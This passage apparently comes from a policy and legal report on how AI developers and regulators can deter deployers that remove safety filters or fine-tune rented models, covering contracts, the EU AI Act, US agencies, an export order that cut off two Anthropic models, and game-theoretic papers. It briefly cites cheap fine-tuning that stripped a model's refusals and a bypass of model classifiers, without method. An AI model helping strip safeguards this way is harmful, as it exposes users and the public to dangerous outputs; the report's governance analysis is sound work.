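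Most deployers would do better to rely on their contract than on competition law, because competition claims are slow and often require proof of market power. A developer that ends a contract without the right to do so is in breach, and normally owes the customer its lost profits, the same loss that made the threat effective. In the invented example, the chain would lose €3m. If the developer withdraws access when it is only 60% sure that the chain removed the filter, it has a 40% chance of owing that amount, or €1.2m on average, assuming that a wronged chain sues and wins.

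Developers limit their legal risk with contract clauses that exclude liability, as Anthropic does in its commercial terms. Many legal systems won't enforce such a clause when the wrongdoing is deliberate, so it gives less protection to a developer that invents a breach to get a higher price.

If the contract has no termination clause, American and English courts generally allow immediate termination only for a serious breach. If it has one, the developer has to follow it, including any period the customer is given to fix the problem. German law normally requires a warning or a deadline for fixing the breach before either side can end a long-term contract over it. French law makes a company liable for ending an established commercial relationship without adequate written notice, unless the other side has failed to meet its obligations.

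The developer can also lose its rights by waiting. Under German law, it must act within a reasonable time after it learns of the breach, and elsewhere the customer may argue that the developer accepted the change by tolerating it. A developer that ignores a missing filter for a year to keep the income may no longer be able to terminate the contract over it.

If the contract allows suspension on reasonable suspicion, the developer can also limit the damages it might owe, because a mistaken suspension interrupts the chain's business for some days but doesn't destroy it.

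### Terms that would be easier to defend

A developer should put its standard in writing before a dispute begins and make it specific enough for a judge to apply, such as a rule against switching off an agreed filter. In light of the Android case, a dominant developer should also apply the rule only to its own model, not to anything else the deployer runs.

The developer should treat similar customers alike. EU law lists "applying dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" among its examples of abuse. If the developer suspends a coding company that competes with it, but only warns a larger customer that made the same change, few judges will believe that safety was the reason. A record of earlier decisions would help the developer show that it has been consistent.

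Evidence matters most when the developer has the burden of proof, as a dominant company does in Europe. The developer should keep the test results and logs that led to its decision. One internal email from the sales department about winning over the customer's users could damage its case as much as Google's documents damaged Google's. If privacy terms prevent the developer from seeing the traffic, the contract can require the deployer to show that its filter works, and allow the developer to suspend access if the deployer refuses.

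A court will also ask whether a milder response would have worked. If the developer could have restored the filter on its own servers, it will need a reason for cutting off the whole service. It might have one if the chain had removed the filter twice before, or if people were in immediate danger.

Finally, the developer should tell the chain what it must repair to regain access, who will test the repair, and how soon access will return. A ban that continues after the chain has fixed everything looks more like an attempt to exclude it than a safety measure. But a deployer that expects to regain access within two weeks has less reason to follow the rule, so the contract could set a longer suspension for customers that hide or repeat a modification.

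## What can regulators do about a deployer that makes a model unsafe?

The judges in the Hilti case told the company to leave dangerous nails to the public authorities. A developer that discovers a deployer has removed a filter could also turn to the authorities, but only if one of them has the power to make the deployer restore it. The European Union has written several such powers into law, but the most relevant ones won't apply before December 2027. American regulators can act today, though mostly after a product has harmed or misled someone.

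### The AI Act's powers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. AI systems are the finished products that people use, and many of them run on general-purpose models such as Claude. The strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones in areas such as recruitment, credit and education. National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, while the European Commission enforces the rules on models through its AI Office.

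The Act puts most duties on the "provider". This is the company that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name, or develops a system and uses it under its own name. If the garden-supply chain builds an assistant on a rented model, the chain is probably the provider of the assistant, and the model's developer is the provider of the model.

| Power | Whom it reaches | What triggers it | Sanction | Does it apply yet? |
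|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, new bans | Providers and deployers | Making intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | Up to €35m or 7% of turnover | From 2 December 2026 |
| Article 25 | Companies that change a high-risk system or make a system high-risk | A substantial modification, a new purpose or a new brand name | The provider's duties, with fines of up to €15m or 3% | No |
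| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Ignoring instructions, oversight, monitoring or record-keeping | Up to €15m or 3% | No |
| Article 79 | Any company responsible for a dangerous system | A risk to people and a breach of the Act | An order to repair, withdraw or recall the system | Yes, but with few duties to enforce |
| Compute test | Companies that retrain a general-purpose model | Using over a third of the original computing power | A model provider's duties, with fines of up to €15m or 3% | Yes |
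| Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | A breach of the rules or a serious risk across the EU | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fines of up to €15m or 3% | Since 2 August 2026 |

The percentages are of worldwide annual turnover, and the maximum fine is normally the higher of the two amounts. Under Article 99, which sets the fines for AI systems, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower amount.

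### Changing a high-risk system

Suppose the chain rents a system that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so the supplier has to assess the system's risks and document how it works. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the chain takes over those duties if it makes a substantial modification to the system, or if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by setting its gardening assistant to rank applicants.

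A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Retraining the system to copy the chain's past hiring decisions would probably qualify, because it could make the ranking discriminatory. Removing a filter that the supplier had relied on would probably qualify too. Rewording a few instructions is harder to classify. The AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank.

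Taking over the provider's duties would be expensive, because the chain would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and show that the altered system meets the Act's requirements. These costs would reduce G, the chain's gain from the modification, even if no authority fined the chain.

The original supplier stops being responsible for the altered system but must help the new provider by supplying documentation, explaining the system's known limits and failures, and giving access for testing. A developer could therefore have to help a deployer it wants to cut off. The duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but this exception seems to help only when the system wasn't high-risk to begin with.

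The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers that don't modify the system but neglect human oversight or record-keeping. They must follow the supplier's instructions, give competent staff the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A chain that dismissed the staff who checked the rankings, or stopped keeping records to save money, would break these rules.

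Article 26 would also help developers learn of problems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the authorities. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must report this and stop using the system. These duties depend on honest reporting, but a deployer that hides an incident would risk a fine for hiding it as well as for the original fault.

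None of this applies to the gardening assistant, because advice about plants and weedkiller isn't on the high-risk list.

### What the EU postponed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU delayed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons: the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

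The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the definition of high-risk systems and Articles 25 and 26. A company that retrains a hiring system or stops supervising it in 2026 therefore breaks neither article, though it may still break discrimination or data protection law.

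The delay also weakens a power that does apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority can investigate any AI system that seems to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must give the company at most 15 working days to repair, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the system from the national market, and other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object.

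But the authority can act only if a system breaches the Act, or if it complies but is both high-risk and dangerous. Most of the rules that an unsafe modification would break don't apply yet, and neither do the sections that define "high-risk". For the gardening assistant, the gap seems permanent. Even in 2029, an authority could find that the missing filter endangered people but that no rule in the AI Act required the filter.

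The amendments also exempt systems that are already in use when the new dates arrive, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. This gives companies a reason not to tamper with an old system in 2028. But a company that removes a safeguard in November 2027 seems to keep the exemption, so the rule may reward companies that make changes early.

The new bans on making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on making child sexual abuse material, are an exception to the delay. They start on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the European Union, they cover a deployer that gets around a system's safeguards to produce such material.

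Whether a deployer has broken the ban on use depends on its purpose. If a company removes an image filter for a reason other than making forbidden pictures, and the system produces one by accident, the company hasn't broken the ban. It might still be liable as a provider if it offered the altered system to the public. Providers must have reasonable safeguards where such pictures are foreseeable, and must correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

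### A third of the original computing power

A deployer can also retrain the general-purpose model underneath its product. The Commission calls an organisation that does this a downstream modifier and treats it as the provider of a new model if the change is significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the Commission judges each case separately, but generally presumes a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

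Engineers measure training in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six. Suppose a developer trained a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A third of that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chain then retrains the model on 100,000 old customer conversations of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens:

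6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The chain would need 100,000 times as much computing power to cross the threshold.

A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks from the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The chain's compute would be about 1/55,000 of the first threshold and 1/550 of the second.

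The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider, and that even a modifier above the threshold has limited duties, mainly to document its changes. This spares thousands of businesses that adapt models harmlessly.

But the computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with ten training examples, for less than 20 US cents. A deployer can also make a model more dangerous without any training, by deleting an instruction, switching off a filter or giving the model a payment tool. The Commission's case-by-case approach might let it treat a small but dangerous retraining as significant. However, its FAQ describes the one-third threshold as the test, so a modifier could reasonably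 expect a change below it not to count as significant.

### How the Commission can act on the developer

The Commission has more power over the company that trained the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, it can demand information under *Article 91*. *Article 101* allows it to fine a provider that ignores an Article 93 request. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

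Such a request could affect deployers indirectly. If the Commission asked a developer to reduce the risk that its hosted model helps with cyberattacks, the developer might add filters on its own servers or check its customers more carefully. But the Commission can require such measures only after an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the EU, and one garden chain's missing filter wouldn't raise that concern. Recalling the whole model would also take it away from every other customer.

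The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect these companies' premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. Other deployers remain under their national authorities, according to the European Union. The authority that can inspect one of these other deployers is therefore usually not the one that supervises the model's developer, and each authority may have only part of the evidence.

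### American federal powers

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Its regulators rely mostly on older laws about consumer protection, product safety and exports, while a few states have passed laws on the most powerful models.

| Power | Whom it reaches | What triggers it | Sanction | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Most companies, but not banks | Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | Orders, including bans, and fines for breaking them | Yes |
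| Product recalls | Makers of cars, medical devices and other regulated products | A safety defect | Repair or recall | Yes |
| Export controls | Suppliers of controlled technology | National security or foreign policy | Loss of permission to supply, fines and prosecution | Yes |
| California's frontier law | Developers of the largest models | Failing to publish safety plans or report incidents | Up to $1m per violation | Since January 2026 |
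| New York's frontier law | Developers of the largest models | Similar failures | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for repeated violations | From January 2027 |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against the garden chain for deceptive or unfair practices. Advertising the assistant as safe after switching off the filter would be deceptive. Removing the filter could also be unfair if it was likely to cause substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the benefits. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. Instead, it obtains an order, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

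The best-known order against a company for how it used AI concerned Rite Aid, an American chain of pharmacies. Between 2012 and 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid had loaded blurry photographs into the system and hadn't checked how often it was wrong.

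In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an order that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for security. It also had to delete the photographs and any software it had developed from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in a limited number of shops and stopped more than three years earlier.

The Rite Aid case concerned careless use of technology bought from outside suppliers, not a modified model, but the FTC could have made a similar order about a missing filter. The ban covered facial recognition from any supplier, so Rite Aid couldn't escape it by switching suppliers. But the ban came too late to stop the searches and could only discourage Rite Aid and other shops from doing the same in future.

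Such orders also depend on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC stopped Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool, from offering a feature that could produce large numbers of fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order, saying it burdened innovation too heavily.

Regulators of particular products have stronger powers. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road safety agency found that the Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla added warnings through a software update, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. Four months later the agency opened a new investigation into whether the update was enough. Tesla makes both the software and the car, so the agency didn't have to work out which company was responsible.

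The Food and Drug Administration has a rule much like Article 25. A company that significantly changes a finished medical device's performance, safety specifications or intended use counts as a remanufacturer and has duties like those of the original maker. A company that bought an AI system for reading X-rays and weakened its warnings could fall under this rule today. The rule probably couldn't cover a hospital that removed a filter from a general chatbot, unless the hospital used the chatbot in a way that made it a medical device.

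Regulators can act fastest where a company needs a permit. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of misrepresenting how safe its cars were and suspended its driverless permits. Cruise had to take its driverless taxis off California's roads that day. But no American regulator issues permits for garden assistants, or for most other products built on a rented model.

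### The state laws on frontier models

California's law applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't cover a deployer that fine-tunes somebody else's model, because a developer must have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself. The garden chain's 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is less than a millionth of that threshold.

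The law also gives the state little information about what deployers do. A developer must report an incident if, for example, a catastrophic risk has materialised and hurt people, but not if it discovers that a customer has switched off a filter. New York lawmakers changed their act to follow California's closely, though they kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The New York act doesn't regulate ordinary deployers either.

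State laws cover deployers more easily when they regulate a particular use. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A company that removed the instruction telling its chatbot not to act as a therapist could break that law regardless of whether it had altered the model or how much computing power it had used.

### The order that switched off two models

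In June 2026 the American government cut off every deployer's access to two models without dealing directly with any deployer. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos model. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who got past the classifiers could therefore have used Fable 5, the stronger model, for that work.

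The government believed it had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order barring foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" from using the models (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign nationals from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Within five hours, requests to either model returned an error that directed users to Opus 4.8.

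The department used its power over exports. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains why the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It is less clear that a customer who sends questions to a hosted model receives an export, since the model never leaves the developer's control. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

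The government said little in public about its reasons. According to AI Central, the directive gave no specific details of the national security risk. The Irish Times reported that officials had feared people could use Mythos to attack critical infrastructure such as the financial system. They had been able to use the model for several weeks, but didn't stop Anthropic from releasing it. President Trump had recently signed an executive order that set up voluntary inspections of new models but gave the government no power to block a release.

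Anthropic, which was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to exclude it, called the order a misunderstanding based on a narrow weakness in its safeguards. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

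Anthropic's complaint about the process is strong, because a company can't easily fix or dispute a weakness that the government won't describe in detail. Its claim that the weakness was minor is harder to judge from outside. A way past the filters on a model with millions of users could lead to far more damage than one deployer's missing filter, but the amount would depend on what the bypass let people do.

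Anthropic later restored general access to Fable 5. The order had cut off deployers in countries where American officials have no authority over them, and the government needed only one company to obey. But it was far too broad to work as a punishment, because customers that had kept all their safeguards lost access too.

A narrower order could name a single deployer. The Commerce Department already keeps a list of foreign organisations that companies may not supply with certain technology without a licence. Adding a deployer to that list might work against a foreign company that had stripped a model's safeguards for military use, but not against an American garden retailer.

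### Enforcement so far

No authority has yet been able to punish anyone under Articles 25 or 26. Model providers have had obligations under the AI Office's supervision since August 2025, and the office has had the power to fine them since August 2026. The European Commission says the office will prefer to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and add formal powers if those aren't enough. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code of practice that helps them meet their obligations. There seems to be no public case of a fine or recall under the new powers.

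European regulators have done more with privacy law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was worried about sexual content reaching children, and Replika had no effective way to check users' ages. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. An age check is in effect a safeguard, but the authority could act on its absence only because the chatbot also handled personal data.

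## Which deters better, and can the two be combined?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours but may not want to lose the customer. A regulator loses no income by punishing the garden-supply chain, but it may take years to act and may never hear about the missing filter. The table assumes that the regulator has the legal powers it needs, which is optimistic because the EU's main rules for deployers don't apply until December 2027 and won't cover a gardening assistant even then.

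| | Withdrawal by the developer | Enforcement by a regulator | Which deters better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, for a hosted model | Weeks for an urgent order, often years for a fine | Withdrawal |
| Detection | Sees traffic on its own servers, unless privacy terms prevent it | Sees little day to day, but can demand records | Depends on the modification |
| Size of penalty | Whatever the model is worth to the deployer | Limited by law, often to a share of turnover | Depends on the substitutes |
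| Reach over suppliers | Its own models only | Any model the deployer uses | Regulation |
| Open weights | Almost no power | The same powers, if it can find the deployer | Regulation |
| Due process | Whatever the contract provides | Notice, reasons and an appeal to a court | Regulation |
| Conflict of interest | Loses income by acting, or gains if the customer is a rival | No income at stake, but political pressure | Regulation, usually |
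| Power over governments | Can refuse to sell, at the risk of retaliation | Weak, especially over the military | Neither |

### The differences that matter most

Speed matters most when an unsafe assistant is already answering questions. A late penalty also deters less, because a manager who switches off a safety filter to meet this year's budget may have changed jobs by the time the fine arrives. Rite Aid says it had stopped using facial recognition more than three years before American regulators banned the company from using it.

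The developer and the regulator notice different things. The developer might notice that the chain's customers have started asking about poisons and getting answers, but not that the chain has dismissed the staff who monitored conversations. An inspector could discover the dismissals from the payroll in an afternoon, but would first need a reason to visit.

Regulation has its clearest advantage when the deployer can switch models. If the chain moves its unsafe assistant to a competitor's model or a downloaded one, the developer has no power over it, but a regulator can still fine the chain. The developer does better across borders because it can close an account in any country, whereas a European authority would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

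Due process slows a regulator down, but it also helps deterrence. Having to give reasons and allow appeals reduces mistaken penalties, and other deployers can learn from published decisions which changes to avoid. But deterrence is weaker when new leadership can undo a regulator's decisions, as happened with the US order against the writing tool Rytr.

Neither method works well against a government. The Pentagon made Anthropic's refusal very expensive, and a regulator is usually part of the same state as the ministry it would have to punish. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems. An independent authority or a court can restrain a civilian ministry, but limits on an army have to come mainly from legislation.

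### When does a fine deter more than losing access?

Suppose the law did cover the chain's filter. The chain has a turnover of €500m, so a maximum fine of 3% would be €15m. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that a regulator will find out, act and impose the full amount, its expected fine is 0.02 × €15m, or €0.3m. Its expected loss from withdrawal in the earlier example was €0.6m. The two threats are equally strong when

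p × €15m = €0.6m, so p = 4%

where p is the chance of the fine. Above 4%, the fine deters more. The table shows how that figure changes with the chain's alternatives and with the size of the fine. The developer still has a 50% chance of finding out and a 40% chance of acting if it does.

| Case | Expected loss from withdrawal | Expected fine at 2% | Chance of a fine that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
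| Starting point | €0.6m | €0.3m | 4% |
| The chain has a backup model ready | €0.44m | €0.3m | 2.9% |
| An equally good model is already on sale | €0.2m | €0.3m | 1.3% |
| An equally good model is on sale and the chain has tested it | €0.04m | €0.3m | 0.3% |
| The fine would be a fifth of the maximum | €0.6m | €0.06m | 20% |

Once the chain can switch to an equally good model, even a 2% chance of a fine deters more than withdrawal. But regulators rarely have reason to impose the maximum on a first offender that cooperates. If the likely fine is €3m, the chance of it being imposed would have to be one in five to deter as much as the developer's threat, and few regulators catch offenders that often.

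Neither threat alone deters the chain in the starting case. Removing the filter and dismissing the staff saves it €1m, and the expected loss from both threats together is only €0.9m. Raising the chance of a fine from 2% to 3% would add €0.15m, which is enough to deter it. A regulator too weak to deter the chain by itself can therefore help deter it if the developer is also likely to act.

Which penalty deters better also depends on the company. Under the same 3% limit, a start-up with a turnover of €5m would face a maximum fine of €150,000. If its only product runs on the model, losing access might cost it €1m. A 20% chance of that is an expected loss of €200,000, which would deter it more than even a certain fine. A supermarket group with a turnover of €50bn could owe up to €1.5bn, far more than its customer-service assistant is worth. Developers are also more reluctant to drop a customer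 of that size, so fines are most useful against large companies, which withdrawal is least likely to deter.

### How a developer and a specialist share the work

These calculations treat the developer's own safeguards as fixed, but a rule for deployers may change how much a developer spends on safety. Economists have modelled this effect with bargaining games.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, studied a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for one trade. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then pays to bring the model to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to pay for further improvement. If the developer's share is δ, its profit is

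δ × revenue − the cost of building the model

and the specialist's profit is the remaining revenue minus the cost of adapting it. In one illustration, the developer gets 80% of the revenue. It brings performance to 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and the product earns 25. The developer receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs.

Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards. They work out how much the specialist will invest for any model it receives, then how much the developer will invest given that response, and finally which revenue split both will accept. A specialist can get a share of the revenue even if its costs are very different from the developer's, because it can refuse the deal, and with only one specialist, refusal would mean nobody makes the product.

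In the basic version, both companies get nothing if they fail to agree, but a real retailer would probably rent another model. The power to refuse also comes before either company has invested, whereas a threat to withdraw access concerns a deployer that has already built its product. The game explains how the two might divide the gains from working together, but it has no stage at which the developer could punish an unsafe modification.

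### Why a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a later paper by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), adds a regulator and a second quality, safety. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The companies then bargain and invest in the same order as before. Each must meet any minimum set for it or leave the market.

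One of their examples has a developer and three specialists in different trades. When the regulator required a safety level of 1.2 from the specialists alone, two of the three products became less safe than with no rule, and so did the three combined. When it also required 0.8 from the developer, safety rose and performance didn't fall. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons are meaningful.

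A simpler case with one specialist shows how this happens. Suppose revenue equals the product's final safety level and the two companies split it equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, because adding more would raise its cost by more than its half of the extra revenue. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare this result with two kinds of rule.

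| | No rule | At least 0.49 from the specialist | At least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

Under the rule for the specialist alone, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves its whole cost of 0.0625. The specialist is left with almost no profit. It adds 0.24 more safety than before, while the developer adds 0.25 less, so the product is slightly less safe.

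In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and the loss can be larger, at about a quarter for a minimum just above 0.375. A minimum below that range changes nothing, and a minimum of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule lowers safety in every version of this simple game in which both companies get part of the revenue.

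"Weak" here means the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without the rule. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a rule to one that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but requires nothing of the suppliers. The suppliers can then relax their own checks. Similarly, if the law required the garden chain to filter dangerous advice, the developer might decide it no longer needed a filter on its own servers. The chain's filter would then be the only one, and removing it would do more harm.

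Rules for both companies can leave each of them better off, as the table's last column shows. Without a regulator, they couldn't reach that result by promising to invest. If the developer had already added 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise and 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The developer would expect this and invest less from the start. Rules avoid this problem because neither company can go back on them.

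Suppose we extend this example so that the developer can threaten to switch off the model if the specialist breaks its promise. By the time the specialist breaks it, the developer has already spent 0.25 on safety. The developer receives half of 0.75, or 0.375, if it keeps supplying the specialist, and nothing if it withdraws. It will therefore keep supplying unless it has another reason to withdraw, such as its reputation with other customers. The specialist knows this, so the threat doesn't bind it as a legal minimum would.

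Neither paper models such a threat, and their assumptions limit what they can show about unsafe modifications. The specialist can add safety but can't remove any. Laufer and colleagues also assume that regulators enforce the minimum perfectly and that customers pay more for safer products. But a gardener can't tell whether an assistant has a filter, so even without a rule the developer may have little commercial reason to invest in safety. A weak rule would then displace less voluntary effort.

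*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a setting closer to the rental market, in which several competing companies each negotiate a fee for access to one developer's model. But the paper assumes that accidents don't damage the developer's reputation or make it liable, so only those companies bear the losses. Reputational damage and liability are the main reasons a real developer might have for dropping an unsafe deployer.

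The models are better evidence against regulating only deployers than for any particular rule. Laufer says they don't measure the effects of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

### Rules for developers first

Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the practical advantages of different rules. They focus on the EU and the UK, and recommend that governments publish voluntary guidance and cover unsafe modifications in any safety rules for developers. They recommend regulating the companies that make the modifications only if those measures are not enough.

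Their main reason is that a few large developers have the money and expertise to assess risks, while the companies that modify models number in the thousands and are often small. Heavy legal duties could drive small companies out of the market, and a regulator with limited staff would struggle to check every company that modifies a model. A company that rents a model may also know too little about it to notice that a change has damaged its safeguards. Many developers say they already monitor their customers and restrict modifications, so a law requiring this would mostly extend existing practice to all developers.

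Williams and colleagues propose requiring developers to work out which modifications could raise risk to an unacceptable level and to guard against them where feasible. They list monitoring fine-tuning for signs of weapons data or weakened safeguards as one duty a government might impose. A developer that found a forbidden modification would have to report it to the regulator, revoke the customer's access, or both. Withdrawal would then be a legal duty, so the customer couldn't expect the developer to overlook the violation to keep the income.

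They see several problems with relying on developers. The regulator might have no power over the company that made the modification. A developer could forbid harmless changes to protect itself, or store customers' conversations for longer than it should. It could also set up a subsidiary to do the retraining that the law forbids the parent company. Many of these duties would be impractical for open models.

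For those reasons, they expect that some modifiers may eventually need direct regulation. They suggest covering a company only if the original model is already regulated and the company either has knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or has other reasons to believe the risk could now be unacceptable. The company would have to register the modification and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had added enough protection.

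This test fits unsafe modifications better than the European Commission's threshold of a third of the original computing power. The test would cover a company that knowingly removed a model's refusals with ten training examples. The garden chain is a less clear case, because Williams and colleagues seem to mean protections that the developer built, and the chain may have installed the filter itself.

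They advise waiting for evidence of harm, and they want governments to investigate whether harmful incidents involved modified models. That link is hard to prove, so the evidence may remain scarce even if the harm is common, a weakness they partly identify. Governments could require inexpensive registration earlier, at least for companies that remove safeguards from the most capable models, and use what they learn to decide whether stricter duties are needed.

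### Liability for developers that keep supplying

A government could also make developers liable for continuing to supply a deployer they know has made a model unsafe. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines this kind of rule, called gatekeeper liability, in other industries. It applies to private parties who didn't commit the main wrong but could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate. An accountant who approves a company's false accounts is a typical example, because the company can't easily sell its shares without that approval.

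A developer that hosts the model fits this description well. In the earlier example, dropping the chain would spare the developer €0.8m in claims and bad publicity, but cost it €1.7m in lost margin, legal costs and retaliation. Withdrawal would become worthwhile if liability added more than €0.9m to the expected cost of doing nothing, as a 10% chance of a €15m penalty would.

That penalty wouldn't be enough for a customer that paid ten times as much, since withdrawal would then cost the developer €12.5m. The penalty has to grow with the customer's value. One way is to take the margin the developer earned from the customer after learning of the violation. If the authorities always found out, the developer would gain nothing by keeping the customer, however large. If they found out half the time, they would have to take twice the margin.

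*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers and proposes a different rule, under which whoever controls the layer that failed should be liable. The chain would then be liable for its own filter and the developer for the model. This seems fair, but it would leave the developer free to keep serving a customer it knew to be dangerous. Gatekeeper liability covers that case, because the developer can stop the harm even though it doesn't control the missing filter.

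The most serious objection is that holding a developer liable for violations it knows about gives it a reason to avoid finding them. It could monitor less or offer more customers terms under which it stores nothing, which would lower d, the chance of detection. The law could extend liability to violations the developer should have noticed, but then the developer might read far more of its customers' traffic than they would like.

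Liability can also make a developer too cautious. If keeping a guilty customer costs the developer much more than dropping an innocent one, it will drop customers on weak evidence. Small deployers would suffer most, since their business is worth the least to the developer. The law should therefore accept any step that removes the danger, such as a filter on the developer's own servers.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) treats both whether such rules are justified and how strong they should be as open questions. Punishing the wrongdoer directly is simpler, so a government needs a reason to involve somebody else. For AI, the best reasons are that regulators can't find most unsafe modifications and that some deployers are abroad or have too little money to pay a fine. These reasons are much weaker for a large domestic retailer that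 a regulator can inspect.

### A duty to report

The law could instead require developers to report suspected serious violations to a regulator, as banks must report suspected money laundering. Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels have proposed a similar duty for professionals such as lawyers and accountants, as described on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. These professionals would meet the duty by reporting their suspicions and wouldn't have to stop the client. Existing liability would still apply.

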